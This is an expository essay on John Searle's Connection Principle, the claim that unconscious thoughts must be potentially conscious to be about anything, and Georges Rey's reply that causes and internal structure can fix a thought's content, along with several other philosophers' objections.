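# Georges Rey's reply to John Searle on whether unconscious thoughts must be able to become conscious

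## Searle's case that unconscious thoughts must be able to become conscious

In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), the philosopher John Searle argued that a mental state can be about something only if it is conscious or could in principle become conscious. He called this claim the Connection Principle. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 34 short commentaries from other researchers and Searle's response to them, "Who is computing with the brain?" One of the commentaries was the two-page "Constituent causation and the reality of mind" by Georges Rey, a philosopher of mind who had already criticised Searle's better-known Chinese Room argument in a 1986 paper.

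Cognitive scientists at the time routinely explained what people can do by positing unconscious rules and inferences that nobody could ever become aware of. For example, linguists posited innate rules of grammar in children, and psychologists of perception posited rapid calculations about size and distance in viewers. Searle objected that nobody had made sense of the idea of a mental state that could never be conscious, and that evidence for such states was therefore irrelevant.

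Searle used "consciousness" in an ordinary sense, to mean the states of awareness that begin when a person wakes from dreamless sleep and last until the person falls asleep again, goes into a coma or dies. He counted dreams as a less intense form of consciousness, and he included the faint awareness of a driver on "automatic pilot", who is paying little attention to the road but would crash if truly unconscious of it.

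Several commentators, including the linguist Noam Chomsky, took Searle to be relying on introspection, the supposed power to look inward at one's own mind. Searle denied this in his response, and he did not believe that any such power exists. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he restated the argument, he points out that a bicycle exists apart from the act of seeing it, whereas without the conscious thinking of a thought, nothing is left for introspection to observe. He also granted that people often know their own conscious states rather badly. His principle concerns what unconscious states are, and he meant it to be independent of how anyone finds out about them.

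### Being about something

Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". The word has no special connection with intending to act. The belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris has intentionality, and so do hopes, fears and perceptions. A person who holds that belief is usually not thinking about it, so the belief is usually unconscious. The myelin that sheathes the person's nerve fibres is not conscious either, and it too contributes to mental life. Searle wanted to know why the belief is mental and the myelin is not.

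Searle answered partly by distinguishing intrinsic from as-if intentionality. We can describe water running downhill as if it were trying to reach the bottom, looking for the easiest route and working out the angle of the slope, but nobody means this literally. A belief, by contrast, really is about something, whatever an observer chooses to say. Searle thought that if we gave up this distinction, everything would become mental, since we can talk about anything in this way for some purpose or other.

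The rest of Searle's answer depends on what he called aspectual shape. Nobody thinks about a thing in every way at once. A man can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, though the two are the same stuff, because he may know no chemistry or may not be thinking of it. He can believe that a point of light is the Morning Star without believing that it is the Evening Star. The aspect is part of what makes a thought the thought it is, so a different aspect makes a different thought about the same thing. The aspect also has to matter to the thinker, and not just to someone describing the thinker from outside.

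Searle (1997), in *The Explanation of Cognition*, equates aspectual shape with what the logician Gottlob Frege called the mode of presentation, and applies it to rules. A driver in Britain follows the rule "drive on the left". Because of how British cars are built, the rule "keep the steering wheel nearest the centre line" would predict the same driving. The driver follows the first rule and not the second, but an observer couldn't tell this from the car's path along the road.

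### The six steps

The article presents the argument in six steps, and the book in seven because it takes the opening more slowly. Step 1 is the distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality, already described. In the book, Searle adds that unconscious beliefs are intrinsic. When we say that a sleeping man believes George Bush is president, he argues, we are speaking literally, and such statements would explain nothing if we were not. Step 2 is the claim that every intrinsic intentional state, conscious or unconscious, has an aspectual shape.

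Searle's argument depends largely on step 3, the claim that no description in purely behavioural or neurophysiological terms can fully capture aspectual shape. The claim is easier to defend for behaviour, because anything a person does to get water is also something the person does to get H2O. Asking the person does not help, since an observer who hears "yes" to water and "no" to H2O still has to work out what the person means by those words. Searle concludes that even all the behavioural facts together do not constitute the fact that someone wants water under one aspect and not the other. He insists that this is not a point about how hard it is to know another mind.

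Searle also makes the less obvious claim that facts about the brain, stated in terms of cells and synapses, are not, as stated, facts about aspects. Suppose a perfect neuroscience gave us a scanner that could show that a man wants water but not H2O. Whoever read the scanner would still be inferring the desire from a pattern of firing neurons, using some law that connects the two. Searle is not defending dualism here, since he says that brain facts are always causally sufficient for mental facts.

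He gets further support from an unlikely quarter. The philosopher Ned Block had put it to him that there might be a zombie, a being with intentional states and no consciousness at all. Searle's answer borrows from W. V. O. Quine, who had argued that everything a speaker does is compatible with translating a word as "rabbit" or as "stage in the life history of a rabbit", and that no further fact decides between them. For a zombie, Searle says, Quine is right. Nothing would make it true that the zombie was after water and not H2O, and where no fact fixes the aspect there is no aspect, and so no intentionality. Human beings differ because their thoughts sometimes do have definite aspects, which Searle takes to presuppose consciousness. This is a powerful way of showing that behaviour is not enough. It does less to show that consciousness is the only thing that could make up the shortfall. (Step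 3 is the premise that Rey rejects, according to Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher who accepts the Connection Principle but not Searle's argument for it.)

Step 4 concerns someone in dreamless sleep who believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. Searle says that, at that moment, having the belief consists only of neurophysiology: "there is simply nothing there except neurophysiological states and processes." The computer scientist Jerry Hobbs, one of the commentators, thought this assumed what Searle needed to establish. In *Matter, Levels, and Consciousness*, Hobbs (1990) complains that Searle recognizes neurons and conscious experience but nothing in between, although science is full of large-scale things made of smaller ones, such as immune systems and geological faults. This is a little unfair to Searle's considered view, because in the 1997 paper he accepts levels of explanation above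 the neuron, provided that they pick out real causes, and he counts "drive on the left" as one. But Hobbs is right that step 4 does not itself rule out an unconscious level of that kind.

Steps 3 and 4 together produce a puzzle. The sleeper's belief has an aspectual shape, there is nothing to the belief just now but neurons, and neurons under a neural description have no aspectual shape. Searle goes quickly from here to his conclusion. Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, slows the reasoning down and supplies what is missing:

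1. While a person is completely unconscious, the person's unconscious mental states consist of neurophysiology and nothing more.
2. By step 3, that neurophysiology does not suffice by itself for aspectual shape.
3. The states have aspectual shape all the same.
4. They must therefore have it because of how they stand, actually or potentially, to some other states.
5. Only conscious states could play that part, and the only relation that would do the job is that of being a possible conscious thought or experience.

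That yields step 5 of Searle's argument, that the notion of an unconscious intentional state is the notion of a possible conscious one. In step 6, he explains that to credit the sleeper with a belief about Denver is to say that the sleeper's brain has features capable of causing a conscious thought with that aspect. Searle compares this to calling a liquid poison, which describes what the liquid can do even when it is not poisoning anybody. He contrasts his view with a picture he thinks most of us hold, on which unconscious thoughts are like fish deep in the sea, with the same shape below the surface as above it. On his account, a thought has no shape of its own while it is unconscious, only a capacity to produce a conscious thought that has one.

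The last item on Ludwig's list is reached by elimination, and Ludwig worries that it may reflect a failure of imagination. Someone who can name another relation that would fix a thought's aspect can accept all the earlier items and still reject the conclusion. Searle himself described the argument as "explanatory though not demonstrative", and Ludwig suspects that Searle had this gap in mind.

Ludwig's main objection is to the second item, and it concerns the word "suffice". If Searle means that the brain facts do not logically entail an aspect, they may still causally produce one, as he says they do when a person is awake, and there is no need to look for anything else. If he means that brain facts in general do not causally produce an aspect, he contradicts his own view of conscious thought. If he means this only of unconscious brain states, he assumes what is in dispute. This looks right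 as an objection to a proof.

This still leaves the question behind Searle's argument, whose pull Ludwig says he feels too. What fact makes an unconscious state a thought about water and not about H2O? If the thought is conscious, Searle can answer that the thinker is aware of the stuff as water. If the thinker is asleep, he can point to the conscious thought that the brain state is able to cause. But he sees nothing to point to for a rule of grammar that could never become conscious. A linguist may write the rule in one form, but other formulations could fit the same speech. Searle asks what in the speaker makes one of them the rule that the speaker is following, and anyone who believes in such rules has to answer him.

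Many people would also be comfortable with where the principle draws the line. It allows for memories, standing beliefs and worries that a person isn't thinking about. It also allows for the repressed hatred of a father that a Freudian might find in a rebellious schoolboy, because Searle thinks repression and brain damage can block a state from consciousness without making it inaccessible "in principle", a phrase he relies on heavily. He calls all of these the shallow unconscious. The principle rules out the deep unconscious, which consists of states that could not become conscious even in principle.

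The philosopher Uriah Kriegel separates two claims in Searle. The first is that only a being capable of conscious intentional states can have intentional states at all. The second, stronger claim is that each unconscious intentional state is itself potentially conscious. A defender of unconscious grammar could accept the first claim, since people who speak are conscious, but the second rules the grammar out.

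### Turning the explanations round

If there are no deep unconscious thoughts, many explanations in cognitive science rely on causes that do not exist. Searle proposed to keep what was true in them through an "inversion", modelled on Darwin's effect on biology. People once said that a plant turns its leaves to the sun because it wants to survive. Biologists have replaced this with two explanations. Secretions of the hormone auxin make the leaves turn, and plants whose leaves turn are more likely to survive. Survival is now treated as an effect of the turning rather than a goal that causes it.

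Searle's best example from the nervous system is the vestibulo-ocular reflex. If you fix your eyes on a word and shake your head, the word seems to stay still because your eyes move in their sockets to compensate. You seem to be unconsciously following a rule to move your eyes by an amount equal and opposite to each head movement. The behaviour also seems intelligent, since it serves a goal, copes with an unlimited range of head movements, and adapts if you put on magnifying spectacles. Searle remarks that any cognitive scientist could tell the usual information-processing story about it.

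In this case, though, physiologists know a good deal of the hardware explanation. Fluid moving in the semicircular canals of the inner ear sets off nerve signals, which enter the brain along the eighth cranial nerve. The signals travel through the brain stem and cerebellum by two parallel pathways, one of which can be modified by learning, and end at the motor neurons that drive the eye muscles. The functional explanation is that the eye movement improves vision by keeping the image on the retina steady. Searle says that once we have both explanations, the rule explains nothing further, and that the only intentionality in the episode is the conscious seeing of the word.

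The example supports Searle's case well, but it may be unrepresentative. A reflex arc that anatomists can trace from ear to eye is very different from producing a grammatical sentence, and an unconscious rule might play no role in the reflex but still play one in language. Searle thinks the two cases seem different mainly because we still know little about the brain's hardware for language.

Searle treats visual illusions in the same way. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal horizontal lines lie between a pair of converging ones, and the upper line looks longer. The standard explanation at the time was that the viewer unconsciously infers from the converging lines that the upper line is farther away and so must be larger. Searle thinks we should say only that the viewer consciously sees the upper line as farther away and larger, and that some largely unknown brain mechanism causes this.

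The functional explanation doesn't restore the missing mental level either, because for Searle a function is just a causal relation that we happen to care about. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, and we call the pumping its function because we value staying alive. Andy Clark, another of the 1990 commentators, found this the weakest part of the inversion. In *Aspects and algorithms*, Clark (1990) argues that the heart exists because natural selection favored hearts that pumped blood, whatever anyone's interests are. If the same is true of parts of the brain, there may be room between neurons and conscious thought for something that Searle's two kinds of explanation leave out.

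The inversion matters most for Chomsky's universal grammar, the set of principles that he thinks every child is born with. Searle agrees that children have an innate device for acquiring language and that it limits which languages they can learn. He rejects only the claim that the device contains rules the child unconsciously follows. He observes that people can see blue but not infrared, and that nobody explains this by a rule against seeing infrared. Chomsky replied in his own commentary that the comparison fails because such a rule only restates the fact to be explained, whereas the principles of grammar are supposed to explain why speakers accept some sentences and reject others.

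## Rey's reply: causes and structure can give a thought its content

Rey's two-page commentary is not openly available, and little is on record about its contents. Ludwig reports that Rey objects to step 3, the claim that no third-person description can fully capture the aspect under which someone thinks of a thing. The reference list printed with Searle's article shows commentators' initials beside the works they cited, and Rey's initials appear beside fourteen of them. Seven are by Dennis Stampe, Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor, Ruth Millikan and Michael Devitt, philosophers who explained what a thought is about by its causes or history. Another is Ned Block's essay on how a thought's role in reasoning helps give it its meaning. The others include studies in psychology and linguistics, and Rey's own paper on the Chinese Room.

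The list of citations doesn't state an argument, but together with the title and Rey's other writing, it suggests a two-part reply. Causes tie a thought to its object, and the thought's internal structure gives it its aspect through the reasoning that structure makes possible. An observer could in principle describe all of this from outside, so if it determines the aspect, step 3 is false. Replacing talk of neurons with talk of computation would not be enough on its own, because step 3 is meant to cover every kind of third-person description.

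### How causes can give a thought an object

The rings in a tree stump indicate the tree's age, even if nobody counts them, because each year of growth causes a ring. Causal theories of content start from cases like this. Perhaps a brain state can be about water because water reliably causes it.

An obvious difficulty for a causal account of content is explaining error. Suppose Anna's brain contains a symbol, W, that usually becomes active when water is nearby. She glances at a glass of gin and W becomes active. We want to say that she has mistaken gin for water. But gin activated W this time just as water usually does, so why not say that W means "water or gin", and that she was right?

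Fodor answered in *Psychosemantics* (1987) by comparing the two causal links. Gin sets off W only because gin looks like water and water sets off W, so if water stopped having this effect, gin would stop too. But if Anna learned to sniff glasses first, gin would no longer set off W, while water still would. Because the gin link depends on the water link and not the other way round, W means water and the gin case is a mistake.

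The other philosophers on Rey's list dealt with error differently. Stampe appealed to what would cause the state if everything were working properly. Dretske at first appealed to what caused the state while the person was learning the concept. Millikan appealed to the condition that had to hold for such states to help the creature's ancestors survive. Devitt, who was mainly interested in names, traced a chain of uses back to an occasion when somebody named the thing.

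None of these accounts relies on consciousness. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, remark that all current attempts to explain intentionality in natural terms rest on the assumption that a state could meet the conditions for having content without meeting those for being conscious. None of these attempts has proved that assumption, but a successful theory of this kind would be a counterexample to Searle's view.

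A causal account would not yet deal with aspects, however. Water is H2O, so whatever water causes, H2O causes. Causes alone therefore don't make W any more about water than about H2O.

### How structure can give it an aspect

In "Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology" (1986), Block suggests what a causal theory leaves out. On his view, a thought's meaning depends both on its relation to the world, which a causal theory might explain, and on its conceptual role, which is the part it plays in perception, reasoning and decision. For example, the desire to photograph the Morning Star and the desire to photograph the Evening Star are both desires for a picture of Venus, but they have different conceptual roles because only the first leads someone to set an alarm for before dawn.

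A thought needs some physical means of playing its role. According to the language of thought hypothesis, which Fodor set out in 1975, thoughts are sentence-like structures in the brain, built from parts that can recur in other thoughts. Crane, in *Consciousness and the mechanical mind*, describes one of Fodor's reasons for the hypothesis, which is that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that Anthony loves Cleopatra can also think that Cleopatra loves Anthony, as we should expect if the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different order. Rey accepts the hypothesis. In Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview With Georges Rey*, he says that mental processes are computations over representations, as in a modern computer, and that these representations belong to a language of thought separate from natural languages such as English.

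"Constituent causation", the phrase in Rey's title, most likely refers to the way such structures have their effects. Tim Crane describes an old puzzle about this in *Mental Causation and Mental Reality*. If someone in London thinks about Chicago, the thought represents Chicago, but it is hard to see how that fact could make anything happen in London. Believers in a language of thought usually answer that the physical form of the representation produces the effects. A vending machine responds to a coin's size and weight, not to its value, and this works because the mint ensures that size and weight go with value. In the same way, the brain could respond to the form of its symbols, provided that differences in form go with differences in meaning.

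Reasoning depends on thoughts having parts. For example, someone might believe that if it rains the game is off, and then learn that it is raining. To conclude that the game is off, the brain has to register that the second thought matches one part of the first. If thoughts had no parts, the brain would need a separate connection for every such pair of thoughts, including pairs that nobody has had before. Rey's title can be read as claiming that the reality of the mind lies in causes of this sort. This reading fits his other work, but it is inferred from the title.

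In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a lecture from the same year, Searle separates the problem of how the sentences in the head get their meanings from the problem of how the brain processes them. Rey's reply needs an answer to both.

### Water and H2O, step by step

Anna wants a glass of water. Ben, a chemistry student, wants a glass of H2O. Somehow neither of them has ever learned that water is H2O. As sentences in a language of thought, their desires might look roughly like this:

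- Anna: WANT [I DRINK WATER]
- Ben: WANT [I DRINK STUFF WHOSE MOLECULES HAVE TWO HYDROGEN ATOMS AND ONE OXYGEN ATOM]

Both desires are for the same liquid, but they have different parts. WATER is a single symbol, so Anna can have her desire without having heard of hydrogen, while Ben must be able to think about hydrogen, oxygen and the number two to have his. Fodor thought this difference was enough to distinguish the two concepts without appealing to conceptual role.

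The parts affect what each person infers. Both believe that water comes out of taps. This belief contains WATER, which is also in Anna's desire, so she concludes that the tap will give her what she wants. Ben's desire doesn't contain WATER, so he doesn't draw this conclusion. They also both believe that anything made with hydrogen can be broken down to release it. From this, Ben can conclude that his drink could be a source of hydrogen, but Anna can't conclude anything about hers.

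In a room with a tap and a bottle labelled "H2O", Anna then fills her glass at the tap and Ben reaches for the bottle. If somebody tells Ben that water is H2O, he will use the tap too. Searle is right that an observer watching only their movements will then be unable to tell the two desires apart. But Ben's use of the tap now depends on a belief that Anna doesn't need. If he forgot it, he would go back to the bottle, while she would keep using the tap.

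This sequence can occur without either of them being aware of it. Suppose that, given how Ben's brain works, his desire could never become conscious, even in principle. By the Connection Principle, it would then have no aspect and would not be a desire. Yet it would still have HYDROGEN as a part and combine with some of his beliefs but not others, and his hand would still go to the bottle.

Fodor and Lepore make the same point about grammar by imagining that a drug company invents a "consciousness pill", which makes people conscious of all the processes by which they learn and use a language. Linguists would no longer be needed, since anyone could find out the rules of English by asking a speaker. But it's far from clear that the pill would refute linguists' theories, which are neutral about whether such a pill is possible. Searle can't be neutral, because on his view whether a rule now in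 someone's head is about anything depends on whether it could become conscious.

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that an unconscious state would always stay the same state if it became conscious. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, your guesses tend to have the right first letter and the right number of syllables. On a standard account, your representation of the word is active, but not active enough to reach consciousness. Once it is, it has very different effects, because you can now say the word. Fodor and Lepore think that a mental state's kind depends partly on its effects, so they infer that the unconscious state and the conscious one may be different states with the same content. If so, some unconscious states with content could not themselves have been conscious.

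### Is the aspect there for the thinker?

Searle requires that an aspect matter to the thinker, so he could object that the story of Anna and Ben describes only their wiring. A library catalogue can list one book under two headings, but we don't suppose that it thinks of the book in two ways. The philosopher Galen Strawson takes this view in the draft *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*. He allows that beings with no experience may contain representations of things, but says they are never aware of anything and so are never in intentional states.

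The catalogue is a poor comparison because it does nothing with its headings. Ben's representation affects what he looks for, what he concludes and what would surprise him, and in one good sense that is what it means for an aspect to matter to somebody. A critic who also requires the aspect to be present in Ben's experience has put consciousness into the definition of an aspect, so the Connection Principle follows trivially. Martin Kurthen and Detlef Linke make a related complaint in a 1995 commentary, *The ontology of aspectual shape*. They say Searle confuses the properties that make a state the state it is with its being present in experience.

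Searle's example of the sleeper doesn't meet the stricter demand either. A man in dreamless sleep experiences nothing about Denver. Searle can point only to the brain's capacity to produce a conscious thought about Denver, and Jürgen Schröder objected, in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle* (1995), that potential consciousness does not preserve aspectual shape as actual consciousness does. One can add that something in the sleeper's brain must explain why he would wake to think of Denver as the capital of Colorado and not, say, as the city where his sister lives. If that something is a structural difference, it is there while he sleeps, and it is a natural candidate for being the aspect.

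I find this persuasive for beliefs and desires, but less so for rules of grammar. Ben's desire can combine with almost anything else he believes, whereas a rule of grammar, if there are such things, affects little besides how a person speaks and understands language. A speaker can't use it to plan a holiday. Two formulations of the rule may well differ in structure, but it is harder to say how the difference matters to the speaker and not just to one part of the speaker's brain. This is a problem for Rey because Searle's principle was meant to exclude this kind of state.

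### Too many contents

The brain contains only physical patterns, although the words in capitals make it look as if the symbols already have meanings. The causal theory has to explain why one of these patterns is about hydrogen, and to do so it must pick out one content from many candidates. When Anna sees water, the causes of W include the water, the light it reflects and the pattern on her retina. When a frog snaps at a fly, the cause is both a fly and a small dark moving thing.

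Strawson's *Real Intentionality v.2* turns this into a general argument that intentionality requires experience. He argues that any account that leaves out experience implies that almost everything has intentionality, even subatomic particles, and that whatever has it has far too much, "perhaps an infinite amount".

Causal theorists have answers to particular cases. Fodor's comparison of links handles the gin case. Millikan can say that the frog's state is about food, because small dark things that were not food did not help the frog's ancestors. Conceptual role rules out some other candidates, since a symbol for a pattern on the retina would not combine with beliefs about taps and thirst in the way that W does. But structure alone can only distinguish two symbols, not determine what either is about, because the parts of a complex symbol need contents too. A theory of content therefore needs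 both causes and structure, and nobody has shown that together they always narrow the candidates to one.

Conceptual-role theories have a problem too. If every inference a person would make with WATER counts towards its meaning, hardly any two people share the concept. If only some inferences count, a defender of the theory has to say which. Fodor and Lepore attacked conceptual-role theories on these grounds. They think a state's causal role helps make it a belief rather than a desire, but doesn't determine what the state is about. According to an abstract on PhilPeople's page for Georges Rey, Rey defended the approach by replying that their attack relied on Quine's assumption that the connections which fix meaning must be available near the surface, and that we have plenty of reason to reject this assumption. Rey's reply is very unlike Searle's view, since it allows that what a person means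 may depend on facts that the person can't easily get at.

Rey later relied less on outside causes than his 1990 citations might suggest. In *Mind, Intentionality and Inexistence* (2005), he argues against "Strong Externalism", the view that a state's content is determined by some real external thing to which the state is causally related. Psychology needs concepts such as *angel*, but angels don't exist, so no state can be causally related to them. In the interview he calls himself a "weak internalist". He thinks some states may have their content through a relation to something outside, but that this makes a difference in only about 5% of the issues.

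This may make the problem of too many contents harder, since a theory that gives up most of the outside causes has fewer facts to determine which content a thought has. Rey does not claim that his account is complete, and in the 2005 article he asks for more patience with theories of intentionality. His reply is therefore much stronger as a challenge to Searle's claim that only consciousness could fix an aspect than as a positive theory of how contents become definite.

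### Thoughts about thoughts

Rey returned to the question in a 2003 paper, *Intentionality Without Consciousness*. In the abstract, he names Searle, Strawson and John Campbell as philosophers who make "sweeping" claims about the link between intentionality and consciousness. His main argument against them is that the "explanatory bases" for ascribing intentional states are independent of those for ascribing consciousness. We attribute beliefs and desires to people because doing so explains their actions and mistakes, and these explanations don't seem to require that the states be conscious.

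Rey applies the same argument to David Rosenthal, William Lycan and Peter Carruthers, who explain consciousness in terms of higher-order states. Roughly, they hold that my anger is conscious when I have a suitable thought or other representation that I am angry. Rey replies that thoughts about thoughts can also occur with no consciousness at either level, an idea he developed in his 2008 paper "(Even Higher-Order) Intentionality Without Consciousness". He admits that the issues are "more delicate" for thoughts about pains, tickles and visual experiences, but still denies that a state becomes conscious merely because another state is about it.

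Searle could answer the main argument by pointing out that people had good grounds for calling something water long before they had any grounds for calling it H2O, even though it was H2O all along. Likewise, our grounds for ascribing beliefs might have nothing to do with consciousness even if beliefs themselves depended on it. Rey therefore needs a principle about what we should take to be real. In the 2005 article, he treats phenomena as real only insofar as genuine explanations need them. Chemists need hydrogen to explain what water does. If psychologists can explain what beliefs do by their causes and structure, without mentioning whether beliefs could become conscious, they have no reason to build that condition into what a belief is. Whether psychologists can do this is partly an empirical question.

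### Does the reply depend on doubting consciousness?

Rey's principle about explanation led him, much more surprisingly, to question whether consciousness exists, in *A reason for doubting the existence of consciousness* (1983). Rey (1988), in *A question about consciousness*, starts from David Hume's criticism of the soul. On Rey's account of Hume, the idea of a simple, unchanging soul looks crude once we attend to the details of our mental lives, and we seem to impose it on ourselves because of the special concern we feel for our own past and future. Rey suspected that consciousness was a similar case. The title of *Reasons for doubting the existence of even epiphenomenal consciousness* (1991) extends the doubt to a consciousness that has no effects.

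The central argument appears in the abstract of a 2016 paper listed on PhilPeople. Psychologists have proposed computational accounts of conscious processes, and an ordinary desktop computer could run them. Most people would not regard that computer as conscious, so they must believe that human beings have something further. Rey thinks there is no good evidence for it. He accepts that people suffer. In the interview he says that the brain's representations of pain can be just as horrible as pain is supposed to be, and that there is nothing beyond them.

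The philosopher David Woodruff Smith thought this suspiciously convenient. In *Rey cogitans*, he says that consciousness is a problem for computational theories of mind, because it seems that a state could function in the same way without being conscious. He adds that it would suit defenders of these theories if someone could show that there was no consciousness to explain.

Rey's reply to Searle requires only that a state can have content without being even potentially conscious. That is compatible with the existence of many conscious states, so the reply does not depend on Rey's view that nothing is conscious in the further sense. Fodor and Lepore, for example, reject the Connection Principle while assuming that consciousness exists and has effects. But if Searle were right that only conscious or potentially conscious states can be about anything, and Rey were right about consciousness,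 then nobody would ever have had a thought. Rey believes in thoughts, so he can hold his view of consciousness only if some reply to Searle succeeds.

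## Where Searle and Rey part, and what the evidence shows

Prata (2022), in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, reports that Rey also faulted Searle's argument for lacking a deductive structure and for resting on "negative conceivables". It is hard to prove a negative existential, such as that there are no unicorns. It is harder to prove that nobody could even conceive of a unicorn, because when we fail to conceive of something, the fault may lie in our imagination. Searle needs a claim of this harder kind, that nothing except a link to consciousness could conceivably give an unconscious state its aspect.

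Searle partly agreed, since he called the argument explanatory and not demonstrative. It is therefore a proposal about what best explains how an unconscious belief can have an aspect, and Rey's combination of causes and structure is one of its rivals.

### Can brain facts fix an aspect?

Ludwig argues that Searle either assumes his conclusion or contradicts his own view of conscious thought. The dilemma depends on how Searle treats the same man awake and asleep. Searle says that the man's neurons are enough to produce a thought about Denver, including the aspect under which he thinks of it, when he is awake but not when he is asleep. Ludwig finds nothing in the argument to justify the difference.

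Searle's response to the commentators doesn't remove the difficulty. He wrote that neurons always realize aspects, much as molecules realize neurons, but that describing the neurons doesn't describe the aspect. Ludwig grants this but points out that it doesn't follow that a sleeper's neurons lack an aspect. Searle has treated a point about what our descriptions entail as a point about what brains can cause.

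Ludwig adds that the dilemma arises for non-mental states at any level of description, not only that of neurons, so it would also protect the symbols in Rey's language of thought from Searle's argument. It gives Rey no positive support, however, and Ludwig himself accepts the Connection Principle. He thinks Searle should have asked what makes an unconscious state this person's and not somebody else's, and that this question would lead to something like the principle. Believers in a language of thought can answer that the belief about Denver is this man's because it combines with his other beliefs and affects what he does, and Ludwig would have to show why that is not enough.

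Searle's account faces more trouble when an unconscious state is causing behaviour. Prata discusses an example that Jerome Wakefield suggested to Searle. Somebody wants a chocolate ice cream and sets off for a nearby shop. On the way she gets into a conversation and stops thinking about ice cream, but she keeps walking towards the shop. Searle allows that unconscious desires cause behaviour, and in *Mind* (2004) he says that an intentional state's aspect enables it to do so. Prata concludes that the desire's aspect has to exist while she is walking. She is heading for the place as an ice-cream shop within walking distance, not as the building near the school, though it may be both. If the aspect belonged only to a conscious thought she might have later, it couldn't affect where she goes now.

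Charles Dunlop had made a similar objection in *Searle's unconscious mind* (2000). He argues that by reducing the aspect to an ability to cause conscious states, Searle tacitly admits that the unconscious state lacks the aspect it would need to explain anything psychologically.

Searle can answer that the woman's neurons keep her on course. In places he says that neurons encode aspects, which exist in the brain as differences in neural structure. But this concedes most of what Rey wants. If those differences are enough to take her to the ice-cream shop, it is hard to see what the mere possibility of a conscious thought adds. Searle would say that it makes the structure mental. Yet a structure that moved her legs in the same way but could never produce a conscious thought would explain the walk equally well.

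The psychologist Bruce Bridgeman, another of the 1990 commentators, suggested how a stored state might lack an aspect. A text file on a disk has no margins or lines until a program formats it for the screen, and perhaps the brain constructs the aspect in a similar way when it retrieves a memory. This is plausible for some features of a conscious thought, such as the mental images that go with it. But the file already determines which words will appear, and a stored desire must already determine what the person wants. The woman in the street, for example, still goes the right way while she talks, even though she isn't retrieving anything.

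### What "in principle" allows

The Connection Principle has to count the schoolboy's repressed hatred as mental while excluding rules of grammar, and it relies on the phrase "in principle" to distinguish them. Searle explained the phrase in a 1994 reply to Fodor and Lepore, which González-Castán (1999) quotes at length in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*. Searle saw no mystery in the phrase and fell back on his comparison with poison.

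González-Castán objects that a poison acts on an animal that already exists, whereas the unconscious state is supposed to bring the conscious thought into existence. A closer comparison would be a seed, which is not itself a tree. The point about existence isn't decisive, because a match can produce a flame that doesn't exist yet. But Searle also calls the sleeper's brain state a belief, and being able to produce a flame doesn't make a match a kind of flame.

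Another question is which obstacles to consciousness count as mere blockages. Searle described people who want water but have a blockage that prevents the desire from ever becoming conscious, and Ned Block calls them the Less Conscious People. On Block's reading, Searle counts their desire as accessible in principle because they have the same brain state that gives the rest of us a conscious desire for water. By analogy, Block imagines the More Conscious People, in whom some brain states that are unconscious in us are conscious.

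Block's example is a rule of pronunciation. Many English speakers pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" but not in "singer". Roughly, they leave it out of "-nger" words formed from verbs that end in "-ng". If you tell them that "to bling" means to look under tables, they will call a person who does so a "blinger", with no hard "g", so they can't simply have memorized a list of words. Block admits that this is only weak evidence for a rule inside the speaker's head. But suppose that there is such a rule and that a certain brain state applies it. The More Conscious People have the same brain state, and in them it is conscious. By the reasoning that counted the blocked desire for water as accessible in principle, we have a blockage, and our rule is accessible in principle too. The same reasoning would make any unconscious rule a linguist proposed accessible in principle.

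Clark reaches a similar result with a hamster. Suppose, as a simplification that Clark doesn't endorse, that consciousness comes from an extra module that monitors and recodes the activity of other modules, and that humans have this module but hamsters don't. If surgeons could give a hamster the module, Searle would have to say whether its earlier states had been accessible in principle all along. Searle might refuse to count new hardware. But a human could be born with the module damaged or missing, and Searle would want to say that this person has beliefs that are blocked from consciousness. Clark asks how Searle could then deny that the hamster has such beliefs too. With enough added hardware, even a cactus might become aware of how sunlight stimulates its growth, but we shouldn't conclude from this that the cactus has thoughts about sunlight now.

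Searle could say that a blockage is a departure from what is normal for the species. But then the blocked person's desire would be about water partly because of what happens in other people's heads, which fits badly with the idea that the desire's intentionality is intrinsic.

He did answer a related objection, that deep unconscious rules would stop being deep once somebody became conscious of them. He distinguished consciousness of an object from consciousness of a mental state. For example, a linguist who reads about the "singer" rule becomes conscious of the rule as a topic, while whatever governs the linguist's own speech remains unconscious. Schröder thinks this distinction doesn't answer the objection. It does seem to work for the linguist, but not for Block's case, because the More Conscious People are conscious of using the rule as they speak.

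Fodor and Lepore think that the difficulty begins with stating the principle at all. They look for a version that is both plausible and "tendentious", which means that it conflicts with something cognitive scientists actually hold. They consider several:

- *No creature could have intentional states without being capable of any conscious ones.* This is plausible, but cognitive scientists can agree, since the creatures whose unconscious states they posit are conscious some of the time.
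- *It is conceivable that any given unconscious thought might have been conscious.* No linguist needs to deny this either.
- *For every unconscious thought, there could be a conscious thought with the same content.* Linguists have such thoughts for a living whenever they think about a rule of grammar.
- *The laws of nature allow each particular unconscious thought to have been conscious itself.* This does conflict with cognitive science. Fodor and Lepore find it implausible because of cases like the word on the tip of your tongue, where becoming conscious may change a state's effects so much that it is no longer the same state.

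Searle's 1994 reply suggests a way round the last problem. He wrote that talk of unconscious mental states is "talk of the causal powers of the system". If so, an unconscious state doesn't have to be able to become a conscious thought, as long as it could cause one with the right aspect. But whether a rule of grammar in the brain could cause a conscious thought of that rule depends on how brains work, and perhaps on what drugs or surgery could do to them. Searle would then need evidence about the brain to rule out universal grammar, which he had hoped to do by analysing the notion of an unconscious thought.

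### What the experiments bear on

Three of the works Rey cited in his commentary contain or discuss empirical evidence: a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, Irvin Rock's *Perception* (1984) and Chomsky's *Knowledge of Language* (1986). Searle thought that no evidence could support the notion of a thought that cannot become conscious, because nobody had made sense of it. But if structure and causes could conceivably give a state its aspect, the notion makes sense, and whether such thoughts exist is an empirical question. Much of the evidence, however, concerns states that people merely fail to report, which Searle does not dispute.

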